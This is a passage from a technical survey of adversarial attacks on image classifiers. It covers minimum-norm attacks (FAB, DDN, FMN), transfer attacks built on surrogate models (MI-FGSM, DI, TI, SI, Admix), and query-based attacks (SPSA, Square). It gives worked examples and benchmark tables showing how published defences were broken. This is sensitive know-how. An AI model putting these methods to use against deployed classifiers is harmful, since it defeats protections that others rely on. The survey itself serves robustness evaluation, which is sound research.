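Whenever the label becomes wrong, FAB records the change to the image, moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues. This lets it follow the boundary while getting closer to the original, whereas DeepFool stops at the first wrong label. At the end, FAB uses three more forward passes to search for a closer crossing on the straight line between the best example and the original.

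FAB has no step size to tune, and the scale of the logits does not affect it. Each distance is a difference of logits divided by the size of its gradient, so multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both by 100 and leaves the distance unchanged.

### An adjustable radius: DDN and FMN

Rony and colleagues' DDN (decoupled direction and norm) turns PGD into a minimum-norm attack by changing the budget at every step. The budget is the radius of an ℓ2 sphere around the original image. If the model misclassifies the current image, DDN multiplies the radius by 1 − γ, and otherwise by 1 + γ. It then scales the gradient to length 1, takes a gradient step and projects the result onto the sphere with the new radius. It scales the gradient because the gradient of cross-entropy can grow by several orders of magnitude during the search.

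In the four-value example with γ = 0.05 and a starting radius of 1, the original label is right, so the radius first grows to 1.05. It then shrinks at every step, passing 0.3227, where the label is still wrong, and reaching 0.3066, where it is right again. From there the radius alternately grows and shrinks, and each pair of steps multiplies it by 1 − γ² = 0.9975. After 28 steps the attack has found a successful change of length 0.3211, while the true distance is 0.3207.

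DDN has no c to search for, so it is much faster than Carlini-Wagner. When Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took under 10 minutes and Carlini-Wagner took more than 35 hours. DDN also made smaller changes to the images in untargeted attacks.

FMN, the fast minimum-norm attack that Maura Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, extends the adjustable radius to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It follows the gradient of the difference of logits instead of cross-entropy. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the radius with the linear distance formula, which would immediately give 0.321 in the four-value example. After that, it shrinks and grows the radius as DDN does, decreasing γ over the run so that the radius settles.

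### Turning a fixed budget into a smallest change

To find the smallest change that fools the classifier, Carlini and Wagner reran FGSM and BIM at different budgets, as Dong and colleagues do, and searched over ε separately for each image. Using a single ε for all images gives a much cruder estimate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this for FGSM, using the smallest ε that fooled the classifier on 90% of the images, which may explain part of DeepFool's large advantage over FGSM in their results.

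A binary search reduces the number of attack runs. It tries the middle of a range, then continues in the lower half if the attack succeeds and in the upper half if it fails. Eight runs narrow a range of 0 to 64 brightness levels to a quarter of a level. If each run takes 100 steps, the search takes 800 gradient steps per image, not counting restarts.

The binary search is reliable only if an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. A perfect attack would meet this condition, because a larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, but FGSM does not, because it always moves by the full ε. On the curved margin, FGSM succeeds only if ε is between 0.138 and 0.362. A binary search from 0 to 0.8 starts at 0.4, where FGSM fails, so it moves up to 0.6 and then 0.7, where FGSM fails again. The search would find no adversarial example in the range, although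 there is one at a distance of 0.14. Increasing the budget in small steps from 0 would find it, but would take more runs.

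## Attacks built on one model and tried on another

An attacker who can't get the target's gradients can still run FGSM, PGD and other gradient attacks on a surrogate model, then try the altered images on the target. These images fool the target to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes, so the success rate of a transfer attack depends on both models.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

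Suppose the surrogate is the four-value classifier with w = (3, −2, 1, 0), and the target is a second linear classifier that gives the same image the same margin of 1.2:

target margin = w′·x + b′, with w′ = (2, −3, −1, 1) and b′ = 1.7.

The attacker knows only w and changes the image by (−ε, +ε, −ε, 0). This lowers the surrogate's margin by 6ε and the target's by 2ε + 3ε − ε = 4ε. The change to the third value raises the target's margin, and the attacker doesn't change the fourth value, although doing so would have helped. The surrogate misclassifies the image once ε passes 0.2, and the target does once ε passes 0.3. An attacker who knew w′ would have needed an ε of only 0.171 for the target.

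The attack transfers because the two models' largest weights agree in sign. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) similarly argue that attacks transfer between neural networks because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between the classes around a given image. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) list ten rival theories, among them similar gradients, overlapping regions of adversarial examples, and a shared reliance on patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. They add that researchers tested most of these theories on weakly defended models or with large budgets.

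Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, measured one thing that models have in common. They attacked the same images on ten classifiers, averaged the ten changes, and compared the average with each image's fine detail. The cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was about −0.2, so the shared part of the attacks slightly blurs the image. For a single classifier, the similarity was close to zero. Sharpening the images beforehand lowered the success of untargeted transfer attacks by 12.7 percentage points on average. But a similarity of −0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the average change's squared length, so most of what the models share remains unexplained.

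### Overfitting to the surrogate

One attack can be stronger than another on the surrogate but weaker on the target. Dong, Liao and colleagues used the Inception-v3 network to make adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet images, with an ε of 16 brightness levels, and tested them on other networks. The table gives the success rates, with BIM and MI-FGSM run for 10 steps each.

| Attack on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 itself | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
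|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| BIM | 100% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 15.1% |

BIM fooled the surrogate on every image but did worse than FGSM on all the other networks. Its success on the ordinary ones fell gradually as the number of steps rose from 1 to 10. Dong, Liao and colleagues attribute this to small regions around an image where one model gives a wrong label and others don't. BIM follows the surrogate's gradient into such a region and stays there.

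*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) compares poor transfer between models to overfitting in ordinary training. The altered image corresponds to the model's parameters, the surrogate to the training data, and the target to the test data. The analogy suggests two remedies, a better optimiser and more varied training data, and most later attacks use one or the other.

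Minimum-norm attacks also transfer poorly. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled Inception-v3 on every image but Inception-v4 on only 18.4%, while FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 26.7%. One likely reason is that a minimum-norm attack stops as soon as it crosses the surrogate's boundary. In the linear example, it would stop at an ε of about 0.2, where the target still has a margin of 0.4.

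### Adding momentum: MI-FGSM

MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, is BIM with a memory of earlier gradients. It starts at the original image with g₀ = 0 and repeats two updates:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇J(xₖ) / ‖∇J(xₖ)‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁).

The size of the gradient varies a lot from step to step, so the attack divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm before adding it to the running total g. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total the attack keeps. With μ = 0 the attack is BIM, and with μ = 1 it follows the plain sum of all the gradients so far. Transfer success peaked near μ = 1. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so the change can't exceed the budget.

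Suppose an attack changes two pixel values over three steps, with normalised gradients (0.6, 0.4), (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4). BIM moves the first value up, down and up again, ending one step above where it began. MI-FGSM's running totals are (0.6, 0.4), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.7, 1.3), all positive, so the first value moves up three times and reaches the full ε.

Dong, Liao and colleagues found that successive updates pointed in more similar directions under MI-FGSM than under BIM. They think the steadier direction carries the image past poor local maxima of the surrogate's loss. They also suggest that steadier updates produce a change with a larger ℓ2 norm, as in the example, and that this alone may help it transfer.

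An attacker can use several surrogates at once, since an image that fools all of them is more likely to fool another model. Dong, Liao and colleagues average the surrogates' logits and attack the result. With three ordinary surrogates, MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 87.9% of images this way, compared with 69.8% using the best single surrogate. Averaging the probabilities instead gave 83.3%, and averaging the losses gave 81.9%. Attacks of this kind won both attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference.

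### Measuring the gradient somewhere else: NI and VMI

NI-FGSM, from Lin and colleagues, uses Nesterov momentum. It computes the gradient at xₖ + α · μ · gₖ, the point where momentum would carry the image, so it can correct the direction before taking the step.

As written, the formula makes this look-ahead tiny. An input to Inception-v3 has 268,203 values, and dividing by the ℓ1 norm makes their absolute slopes add up to 1. With ten steps and a budget of 16 brightness levels, the look-ahead changes each value by less than a ten-thousandth of a level on average. The look-ahead matters only if the program divides by the mean absolute slope instead. MI-FGSM behaves the same either way because it uses only the signs of g.

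VMI-FGSM samples the surrounding area. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, define a correction

V(x) = (average of ∇J at N random points near x) − ∇J(x)

and replace ∇J(xₖ) in the momentum update with ∇J(xₖ) + V(xₖ₋₁). If the gradient changes little between two steps, the two single-point gradients nearly cancel, and what remains is roughly the average gradient around the image. This smooths out bumps that belong to the surrogate alone. Wang and He use 20 random points, up to 1.5ε away in each value, so every step takes 21 gradients instead of one. The same correction added to NI-FGSM gives VNI-FGSM.

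### Altering the image or the gradient: DI, TI, SI and Admix

Before measuring the gradient at each step, DI-FGSM has probability p of enlarging the image to a random size and padding it with zeros in random positions. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, took the idea from a defence that resizes images at random to disrupt attacks. They also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing and padding transferred best. With p = 0.5 and a budget of 15 levels, adding DI to BIM raised the success rate of attacks built on Inception-v3 and tried on Inception-v4 from 14.8% to 35.5%. Adding momentum instead gave 36.6%, and adding both gave 63.9%. Setting p to 1 improves transfer further but weakens the attack on the surrogate, which then never processes the image in its original form.

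TI-FGSM targets defended models in particular. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) compared maps of the image regions that networks rely on. Ordinary networks relied on similar regions, but defended networks relied on different ones, so a change fitted closely to an ordinary surrogate's regions may miss those that a defended target relies on. They therefore maximise a weighted sum of the losses over many shifted copies of the image. With shifts of up to seven pixels each way, that would take 15 × 15 = 225 gradients per step.

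Convolutional networks respond almost identically to slightly shifted images, so the attack needs to compute the gradient only once. It can then shift the gradient instead of the image and average the shifted versions. This is the same as blurring the gradient with a kernel, a small grid of weights. For example, suppose three neighbouring pixels have slopes of 4, −1 and 4 and the kernel is (¼, ½, ¼). The middle slope becomes 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the attack now changes the middle pixel in the same direction as its neighbours.

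The SI method averages the gradient over copies of the image with all pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Lin and colleagues found that the average loss of four networks hardly changed when they multiplied images by factors from 0.1 to 1.3, though they don't know why. Each copy therefore acts as an extra surrogate that needs no training. The smallest factor, 1/16 (0.0625), is below the range they tested.

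*Admix* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2021) adds a faint second image to the input x and keeps the label of x. It computes gradients on γ · (x + η · x′), where x′ is a random image from another class, η is 0.2 and γ runs through the same five scales as SI. With η = 0, Admix is the same as SI. Mixing the two images and their labels on equal terms, as some training methods do, reduced success on the surrogate from 100% to 71.8% and raised transfer to Inception-v4 only from 43.6% to 44.2%.

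*Rethinking Mixup for Improving the Adversarial Transferability* (2023) attributes Admix's success to moving the image towards places where the boundaries of several other classes meet. In this view, keeping the second image faint protects the gradient but also limits the effect. The paper's own attack, MIST, mixes two images equally and computes a separate gradient for each.

The next table collects results from Wang and He and from Wang and colleagues. Both teams used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, 16 brightness levels and 10 steps. In these results, DI, TI, SI and Admix are all added to MI-FGSM.

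| Attack | Gradients per step | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 1 | 43.6% | 35.7% | 6.2% |
| NI | 1 | 51.7% | 41.3% | 6.0% |
| VMI | 21 | 71.7% | 60.2% | 17.5% |
| DI | 1 | 64.3% | 53.2% | 9.3% |
| TI | 1 | 48.8% | 39.5% | 13.2% |
| SI | 5 | 69.4% | 62.7% | 17.3% |
| Admix | 15 | 82.6% | 75.2% | 19.2% |

Admix has the highest success rates but uses three times as many gradients as SI. SI does about as well as VMI with a quarter as many gradients. Among the attacks that use one gradient per step, DI is best against the ordinary targets and TI is best against the defended one. NI does not help against the defended target.

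An attack in a software library may differ from the attack of the same name in the table. Torchattacks runs DIFGSM and TIFGSM without momentum unless the user turns it on, and its VMIFGSM samples 5 nearby points, not 20. By default, its TIFGSM also resizes the image half the time, which combines TI with DI, so a user who reports "TI-FGSM, default settings" has not run the TI-FGSM in the table.

### When the surrogate is the target

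Each of these attacks in Torchattacks takes one model, which the documentation describes as the "model to attack". If a user passes in the classifier under test, MI-FGSM computes gradients through that classifier and is a white-box attack, even though its inventors designed it for transfer. A 100% success rate would show that the classifier isn't robust at that budget, but not how often an attacker with only a surrogate would succeed. On Inception-v3, for example, MI-FGSM succeeded on every image when it used that network's own gradients, and on 53.6% to 69.8% when it used those of three other networks.

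An average can also hide the difference between an attack's success on the surrogate, the model it was built on, and its success on other models. Lin and colleagues report average success rates of 24.0% for FGSM and 23.8% for BIM over seven networks, but one of the seven is the surrogate. Over the other six, FGSM averages 16.9% and BIM 11.1%.

Researchers can easily use the same model as both surrogate and target by accident, especially on CIFAR-10, where the robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard are a natural choice for both roles. Jiang and Chen (2026) guard against this in *The Scissors Effect* with scripts that stop if a model appears in both roles.

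### Ordinary surrogates against defended targets

Transfer success varies widely even among ordinary networks. In Dong, Liao and colleagues' tests of single surrogates, MI-FGSM's success rates between ordinary networks ranged from 35.6% to 69.8%. The rate also depended on the direction of transfer, at 53.6% from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 and 35.6% from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152. Against three adversarially trained networks, the rates were between 7.8% and 26.1%.

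Those three networks turned out to be poor defences. Their makers had trained them partly on adversarial examples from other models, which protects mainly against simple transfer attacks. In 2019, Lin and colleagues combined SI, NI, TI and DI on four ordinary surrogates and fooled the three networks on 93.5% of images on average. Because the networks were poor defences, this result does not show that transfer attacks had beaten adversarial training in general.

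RobustBlack tests this with stronger defences and a smaller budget. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks, nine of them transfer attacks, on 5,000 ImageNet images with an ε of 4/255, the budget that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. Most of the transfer attacks used an ordinary WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate. They first attacked two ResNet-50 models, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, so that a difference in architecture couldn't affect the comparison. They then attacked nine robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard.

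All but one of the transfer attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time against the ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives success rates against three adversarially trained targets. The last row is for AutoAttack, which can use the target's gradients.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| DI-FGSM | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| TI-FGSM | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
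| VMI-FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Admix | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| AutoAttack | 50.5% | 43.8% | 26.0% |

An evaluator who used only these transfer attacks would conclude that the defended ResNet-50 keeps almost all its accuracy, although AutoAttack breaks 44% of the images. Even with four times the budget, none of the transfer attacks reached a 20% success rate against it. Running MI-FGSM for five times as many steps raised its success rate only from 10.5% to 12.7%.

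One of the nine robust models shows how much the pairing of surrogate and target matters. It mixes the outputs of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one, and it ranks second of the nine against AutoAttack, with 58.5% robust accuracy. Yet MI, DI and VMI succeeded against it more often than against networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the attacks transfer to its ordinary half, which resembles the surrogates used to build them.

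Newer attacks still mostly fail against adversarially trained models. Liang and Pun tried six attacks from 2023 to 2025 on such models and reported a success rate of 12.1%, which fell to 10.3% when they sharpened the images first.

### Robust surrogates

Djilani and colleagues then replaced the ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one, keeping the same architecture for attacks that use a single surrogate. This raised success against robust targets by about 6.4 percentage points on average. Ghost Networks, an attack that imitates many surrogates by randomly disturbing the connections of one, rose from 0.5% to 8.2% success on the Swin-L. The highest rate on that model was 12.6%, from BASES, an attack that also queries the target. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, however, ordinary surrogates did 35 percentage points better on average. Ghost Networks succeeded there on 49.4% of images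 with an ordinary surrogate and on 18.0% with a robust one.

The pattern fits the idea that similar gradients make attacks transfer. Djilani and colleagues compared the models' gradients on 1,000 images and found that the robust targets' gradients were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. They advise matching the surrogate's robustness to the target's.

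Jiang and Chen found results that complicate this advice. They compared six versions of ResNet-50 as surrogates, one with ordinary training and five adversarially trained at increasing budgets. The target was an ordinary Swin-B, and the attack budget was 16/255.

| Surrogate's training budget | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with DI | Effect of DI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
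| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

A slightly robust surrogate more than doubled MI-FGSM's success on an ordinary target, but most of this advantage disappeared as the surrogate became more robust. (These rates include images that the target mislabels without any attack, so they somewhat overstate the attack's success.) RobustBlack found the opposite for ordinary targets, but it used a highly robust surrogate and a quarter of the attack budget, and either difference could explain the result.

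The choice of surrogate, the model an attack is built on, can matter more than the choice of attack. Jiang and Chen built ten attacks, published between 2018 and 2024, on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on a Swin-B. Success rates ranged from 21.8% to 25.6%, with MI-FGSM at 23.9%. Admix had nearly doubled MI-FGSM's success rate between Inception networks, but here it beat MI-FGSM by less than two percentage points. Switching to a robust surrogate raised MI-FGSM's success rate to 42.2%.

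Even that number depends on the software. With the same robust surrogate and target, MI-FGSM succeeded on 68.6% of images in Torchattacks and 42.2% in another library, TransferAttack. The two libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image preparation, so only rates from the same library and set-up are comparable.

DI strengthens attacks built on ordinary surrogates but weakens those built on robust ones. Against four ordinary targets, always resizing the image raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% with an ordinary surrogate and lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% with a robust one. Jiang and Chen tentatively suggest that an ordinary model's gradient changes erratically between neighbouring points, so averaging over resized copies removes noise, whereas a robust model's gradient is already steady and resizing only distorts it.

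Jiang and Chen built a switch, CG-DI, on this idea. It compares the gradient at the original image with the gradients at points within 1/255 of it and turns DI off if their average cosine similarity is above 0.92. The average was about 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the robust one. Leaving DI off gained the robust surrogate 10.3 points in the comparison above. With the threshold fixed beforehand, the test correctly predicted whether DI would help or harm for all seven ImageNet surrogates that had not been used to set it. On CIFAR-100, where DI's effect was at most 1.5 points, it was right for only three of seven. Jiang and Chen found no advantage over checking how the surrogate was trained, so an attacker who knows that does not need the switch.

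## Attacks that see only the model's scores: SPSA and Square

The success of a transfer attack depends on how closely its surrogate resembles the target. An attacker who can query the target and read its class scores doesn't need a surrogate. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes two common ways to attack using only these scores. One, used by SPSA, is to estimate the gradient by comparing scores at nearby points and then follow the estimate, much as PGD follows the true gradient. The other, used by Square, is to make random changes to the image and keep those that lower the true class's score.

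SPSA and Square usually try to push the margin below zero while staying within a query budget and a perturbation budget. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines an attack as failed if it runs out of queries while the model still classifies the image correctly.

### Estimating the gradient: SPSA

SPSA stands for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, a method that James Spall published in 1992 for minimising functions whose slopes are unavailable. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned it into an attack on image classifiers. Instead of testing one value at a time, SPSA changes every value at once and gets a rough estimate of all the slopes from two queries:

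1. Choose +1 or −1 at random for every value in the image. Call this list of signs v.
2. Query the model at x + δv and at x − δv, where δ is a small number.
3. Compute the estimate g = v · [m(x + δv) − m(x − δv)] / (2δ), where m is the margin.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with new signs and average the n estimates.
5. Move the image against the average, return to the permitted region, and start again.

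In the four-value example, the margin is 1.2 and its gradient is w = (3, −2, 1, 0). If all four signs are +1, the two queries return 1.2 + 2δ and 1.2 − 2δ. Their difference divided by 2δ is 2, so the estimate is (2, 2, 2, 2). The second value has the wrong sign, so an attacker who followed this estimate and lowered all four values by ε would reduce the margin by only 2ε, while the best change reduces it by 6ε.

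Other signs give other estimates. The table lists four of the 16 possible sign vectors.

| Signs v | w·v | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
| (1, 1, −1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 6 | (6, −6, 6, 6) |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | 4 | (4, −4, −4, 4) |

The first three entries of these estimates average 3, −2 and 1, the true slopes. The last entry averages 3. Changing the last sign to −1 in each vector gives four more vectors, whose estimates have the last entry reversed and the others unchanged, so the last entry averages 0 over all eight. The remaining eight vectors are these with every sign reversed, and they give the same estimates. The average over all 16 is therefore exactly w.

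### How noisy the estimate is

On a linear margin, the estimate for value i is

gᵢ = vᵢ(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) = wᵢ + Σ wⱼvⱼvᵢ, summed over all j other than i,

because vᵢ² = 1. Each product vⱼvᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the products for different j are independent. Each product has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so gᵢ has mean wᵢ and

Var(gᵢ) = Σ wⱼ², again summed over all j other than i.

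The noise in one value's estimate comes entirely from the other values, which change at the same time. In the example, the variances of the four estimates are 5, 10, 13 and 14. The fourth value has no effect on the margin, but its estimate is the noisiest. Averaging n estimates divides each variance by n.

When an image has thousands of values, the noise in a single estimate is much larger than the slope being estimated. Suppose that all 3,072 slopes of a CIFAR-10 image have the same size a. The standard deviation of each estimate is then a√3,071, or about 55a. Reducing the noise to the size of the slope requires averaging about 3,071 estimates, which take 6,142 queries. Measuring the slopes one at a time would take half as many.

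SPSA is still useful because an attack doesn't need accurate slopes. It needs a direction that agrees with the gradient better than chance would. For a margin that is linear near the image, the cosine similarity between the averaged estimate and the true gradient is about

1 / √(1 + (D − 1)/n),

where D is the number of values. With 256 estimates, this comes to 0.28 for a CIFAR-10 image, and with 8,192 estimates to 0.85. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and for that even 8,192 estimates give a similarity of only 0.23.

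Uesato and colleagues measured how much similarity an attack needs in practice, though they didn't use these terms. They attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet images, with an ε of two brightness levels and up to 300 steps. The table shows the model's accuracy after each attack and the similarity that the formula gives for a 224 × 224 image. NES is closely related to SPSA. ZOO is an older attack that estimates the slopes of individual values and changes only those.

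| Estimates per step | Similarity to the gradient | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.04 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 0.06 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 0.12 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0.23 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A similarity of 0.12 was enough to fool an undefended network on nearly every image. CIFAR-10 images were easier to attack, as the formula predicts. SPSA cut an ordinary network's accuracy on them from 94.5% to below 5% with 2,048 queries per image.

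### SPSA against published defences

For their main experiments, Uesato and colleagues chose settings that would find adversarial examples reliably, regardless of how much computation they required. SPSA averaged 8,192 gradient estimates per step for up to 100 steps. Each estimate took two queries, so an attack could use up to about 1.6 million queries, though many succeeded within ten steps.

Uesato and colleagues tested five defences. The table gives each defence's accuracy under the kind of attack its inventors had used, then under the attack Uesato's team chose. The budgets are ℓ∞ limits, measured in brightness levels.

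| Defence | Images and budget | Original kind of attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2 | 15% | 0% (SPSA) |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8 | 75% | 10% (SPSA) |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2 | 75% | 0% (PGD) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2 | 36% | 1% (gradients over random resizings) |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8 | 47% | 51% (SPSA) |

SPSA caused only two of the four collapses. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so PGD could compute gradients through it and the classifier together. The original test had used a transfer attack built on the classifier alone. The attack on random resizing followed gradients measured under freshly drawn resizings.

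The two defences that SPSA broke have no usable gradient. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards the kind of image the classifier saw in training. This takes many steps, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing as it passes back through them. SPSA needs only the final scores, so it can attack the whole system as it is. PixelDefend is slow to run, so Uesato and colleagues attacked it on only 100 images. They suspect that a longer attack would succeed on more of them.

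Against an adversarially trained network, SPSA did worse than PGD and broke only 0.2% of images that PGD had not. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar gap on another adversarially trained network, which kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. Both papers used SPSA to check for gradient masking, because if an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients beats PGD, something is wrong with the gradients that PGD follows.

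The check is less informative when SPSA is the weaker attack, particularly if it had few queries. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran SPSA with 256 samples per step for 15 steps. Even on an undefended ResNet-18 trained for 20 epochs, SPSA left 12% accuracy, while PGD left 0%. On a network trained with a cap on the size of its weight updates, SPSA left 41% and PGD 11.5%, so this network would pass the check. AutoAttack, which combines gradient attacks with Square, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Gomes's accuracies move in steps of at least half a point, which suggests 200 test images or fewer, but the gaps between attacks are far too large to be due to chance.

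### NES and attacks that see only labels

NES, short for natural evolution strategies, also estimates the gradient from pairs of nearby points. According to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), it draws the changes from a Gaussian distribution and runs PGD with the estimated gradient. SPSA uses random signs because Spall's general formula divides by each entry of v, and a Gaussian entry can be very close to zero. NES multiplies by the entries instead, so entries near zero don't cause this problem.

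On a linear margin, the Gaussian version has a variance of Σ wⱼ² + 2wᵢ², with the sum again leaving out value i. For the first value in the example, the variance is 23, compared with 5 for SPSA. With thousands of values, the extra term is negligible, which is consistent with the nearly identical results of SPSA and NES on ImageNet.

A label-only attack can't use either estimate, because nearby points nearly always get the same label. HopSkipJump deals with this by working at the boundary between two labels, where small changes do alter the answer. It starts from an image that the model already mislabels and repeats three steps:

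1. Find the boundary by a binary search along the line between the mislabelled image and the original.
2. Query random points close to the boundary and use their labels to estimate which direction leads further into the wrong class.
3. Choose a step size from a geometric progression and move in that direction.

The next binary search then ends closer to the original than the last one. HopSkipJump is therefore a minimum-norm attack, whereas SPSA and Square are fixed-budget attacks. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 59 black-box attacks, describes the same contrast between label-only and score-based attacks in general. Scores contain more information than labels, and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) calls score-based attacks generally stronger and harder to defend against.

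### Searching at random: Square

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do without slopes altogether. Their ℓ∞ attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. A fixed schedule sets its size.
3. For each colour channel, choose + or − at random and set every value in the square to its original plus or minus ε.
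4. Query the model. If the margin is lower than the lowest so far, keep the new square. Otherwise, undo it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

The attack clips pixel values that would leave the valid range and keeps all the others exactly ε away from the original, so the change sits at a corner of the ℓ∞ cube. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful attacks on neural networks tend to end at the corners, so the search doesn't query points inside the cube.

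Here is the search on the four-value example, with ε = 0.21 and each value treated as its own square. Plus and minus signs show which way each value has moved.

| Query | Change tried | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, +, +, +) | 1.62 | random start |
| 2 | (−, +, +, +) | 0.36 | keep |
| 3 | (−, −, +, +) | 1.20 | undo |
| 4 | (−, +, −, +) | −0.06 | wrong label |

The random start made the margin worse than the original 1.2, but the attack succeeded after three more queries. A real attack chooses its squares at random, so it would often propose changes that don't help.

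The squares shrink as the attack goes on. Let p be the share of the image that a square covers, so its side is about √p times the image's width. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries. If p starts at 5% on a 224-pixel image, the side is 50 pixels at first, 25 after 50 queries, 13 after 1,000 and 3 after 8,000. Large squares can lower the margin a lot while most of the pattern is still random. Later, a large square would undo more good changes than it adds, so the attack refines the pattern with smaller ones.

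The starting p is the only setting to choose, and the choice matters little. On an ordinary ResNet-50, every value from 1.25% to 40% fooled the network on all images, using fewer than 140 queries on average. Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, also tried changing the schedule and placing several squares at once. The best alternative schedule lowered the ResNet-50 average only from 78 queries to 74, and placing 16 squares per step raised it to 194.

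### The ℓ2 version

Under ℓ2, a single limit covers the changes to all the values, so the attack can't enlarge the change in one place without reducing it in another. The ℓ2 version of Square picks two windows at random, erases the change in one and uses the freed allowance to enlarge the change in the other. For example, if the changes in two separate windows of a grey image have lengths 0.3 and 0.4, the attack can erase one and give the other a length of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, which keeps the total length the same.

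The new change has two peaks of opposite sign and fades away from them, rather than being a flat square. This shape imitates the changes that gradient attacks tend to find under ℓ2, which are large in a few places and slight elsewhere. The attack adds the pattern to the change already in the window and scales the sum to the available length. It starts from a 5 × 5 grid of such patterns instead of stripes.

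### Why squares work

The argument for squares applies to convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small filters across the image. A filter responds most strongly to a change that fills its whole window. Suppose the attacker may change 36 pixels and the filter is 3 × 3. The filter fits inside a 6 × 6 square in 4 × 4 = 16 positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle in 14, a 3 × 12 rectangle in 10, and a 2 × 18 rectangle in none. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the shape closest to one, always allows the most positions.

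The Square Attack paper justifies using one sign per colour channel on the grounds that neighbouring pixels often have similar slopes. If all the slopes in a 50 × 50 patch are equal, shifting the whole patch in one direction has 2,500 times the effect of shifting one pixel. With an independent random sign at each pixel, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about 50 times the effect of one pixel.

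The next table shows how much each choice contributes by comparing the number of queries that different versions of the attack needed. The target was an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. Every version fooled the network on every image.

| Shape of each change | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | independent | stripes | 401 | 48 |
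| Scattered pixels | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | independent | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

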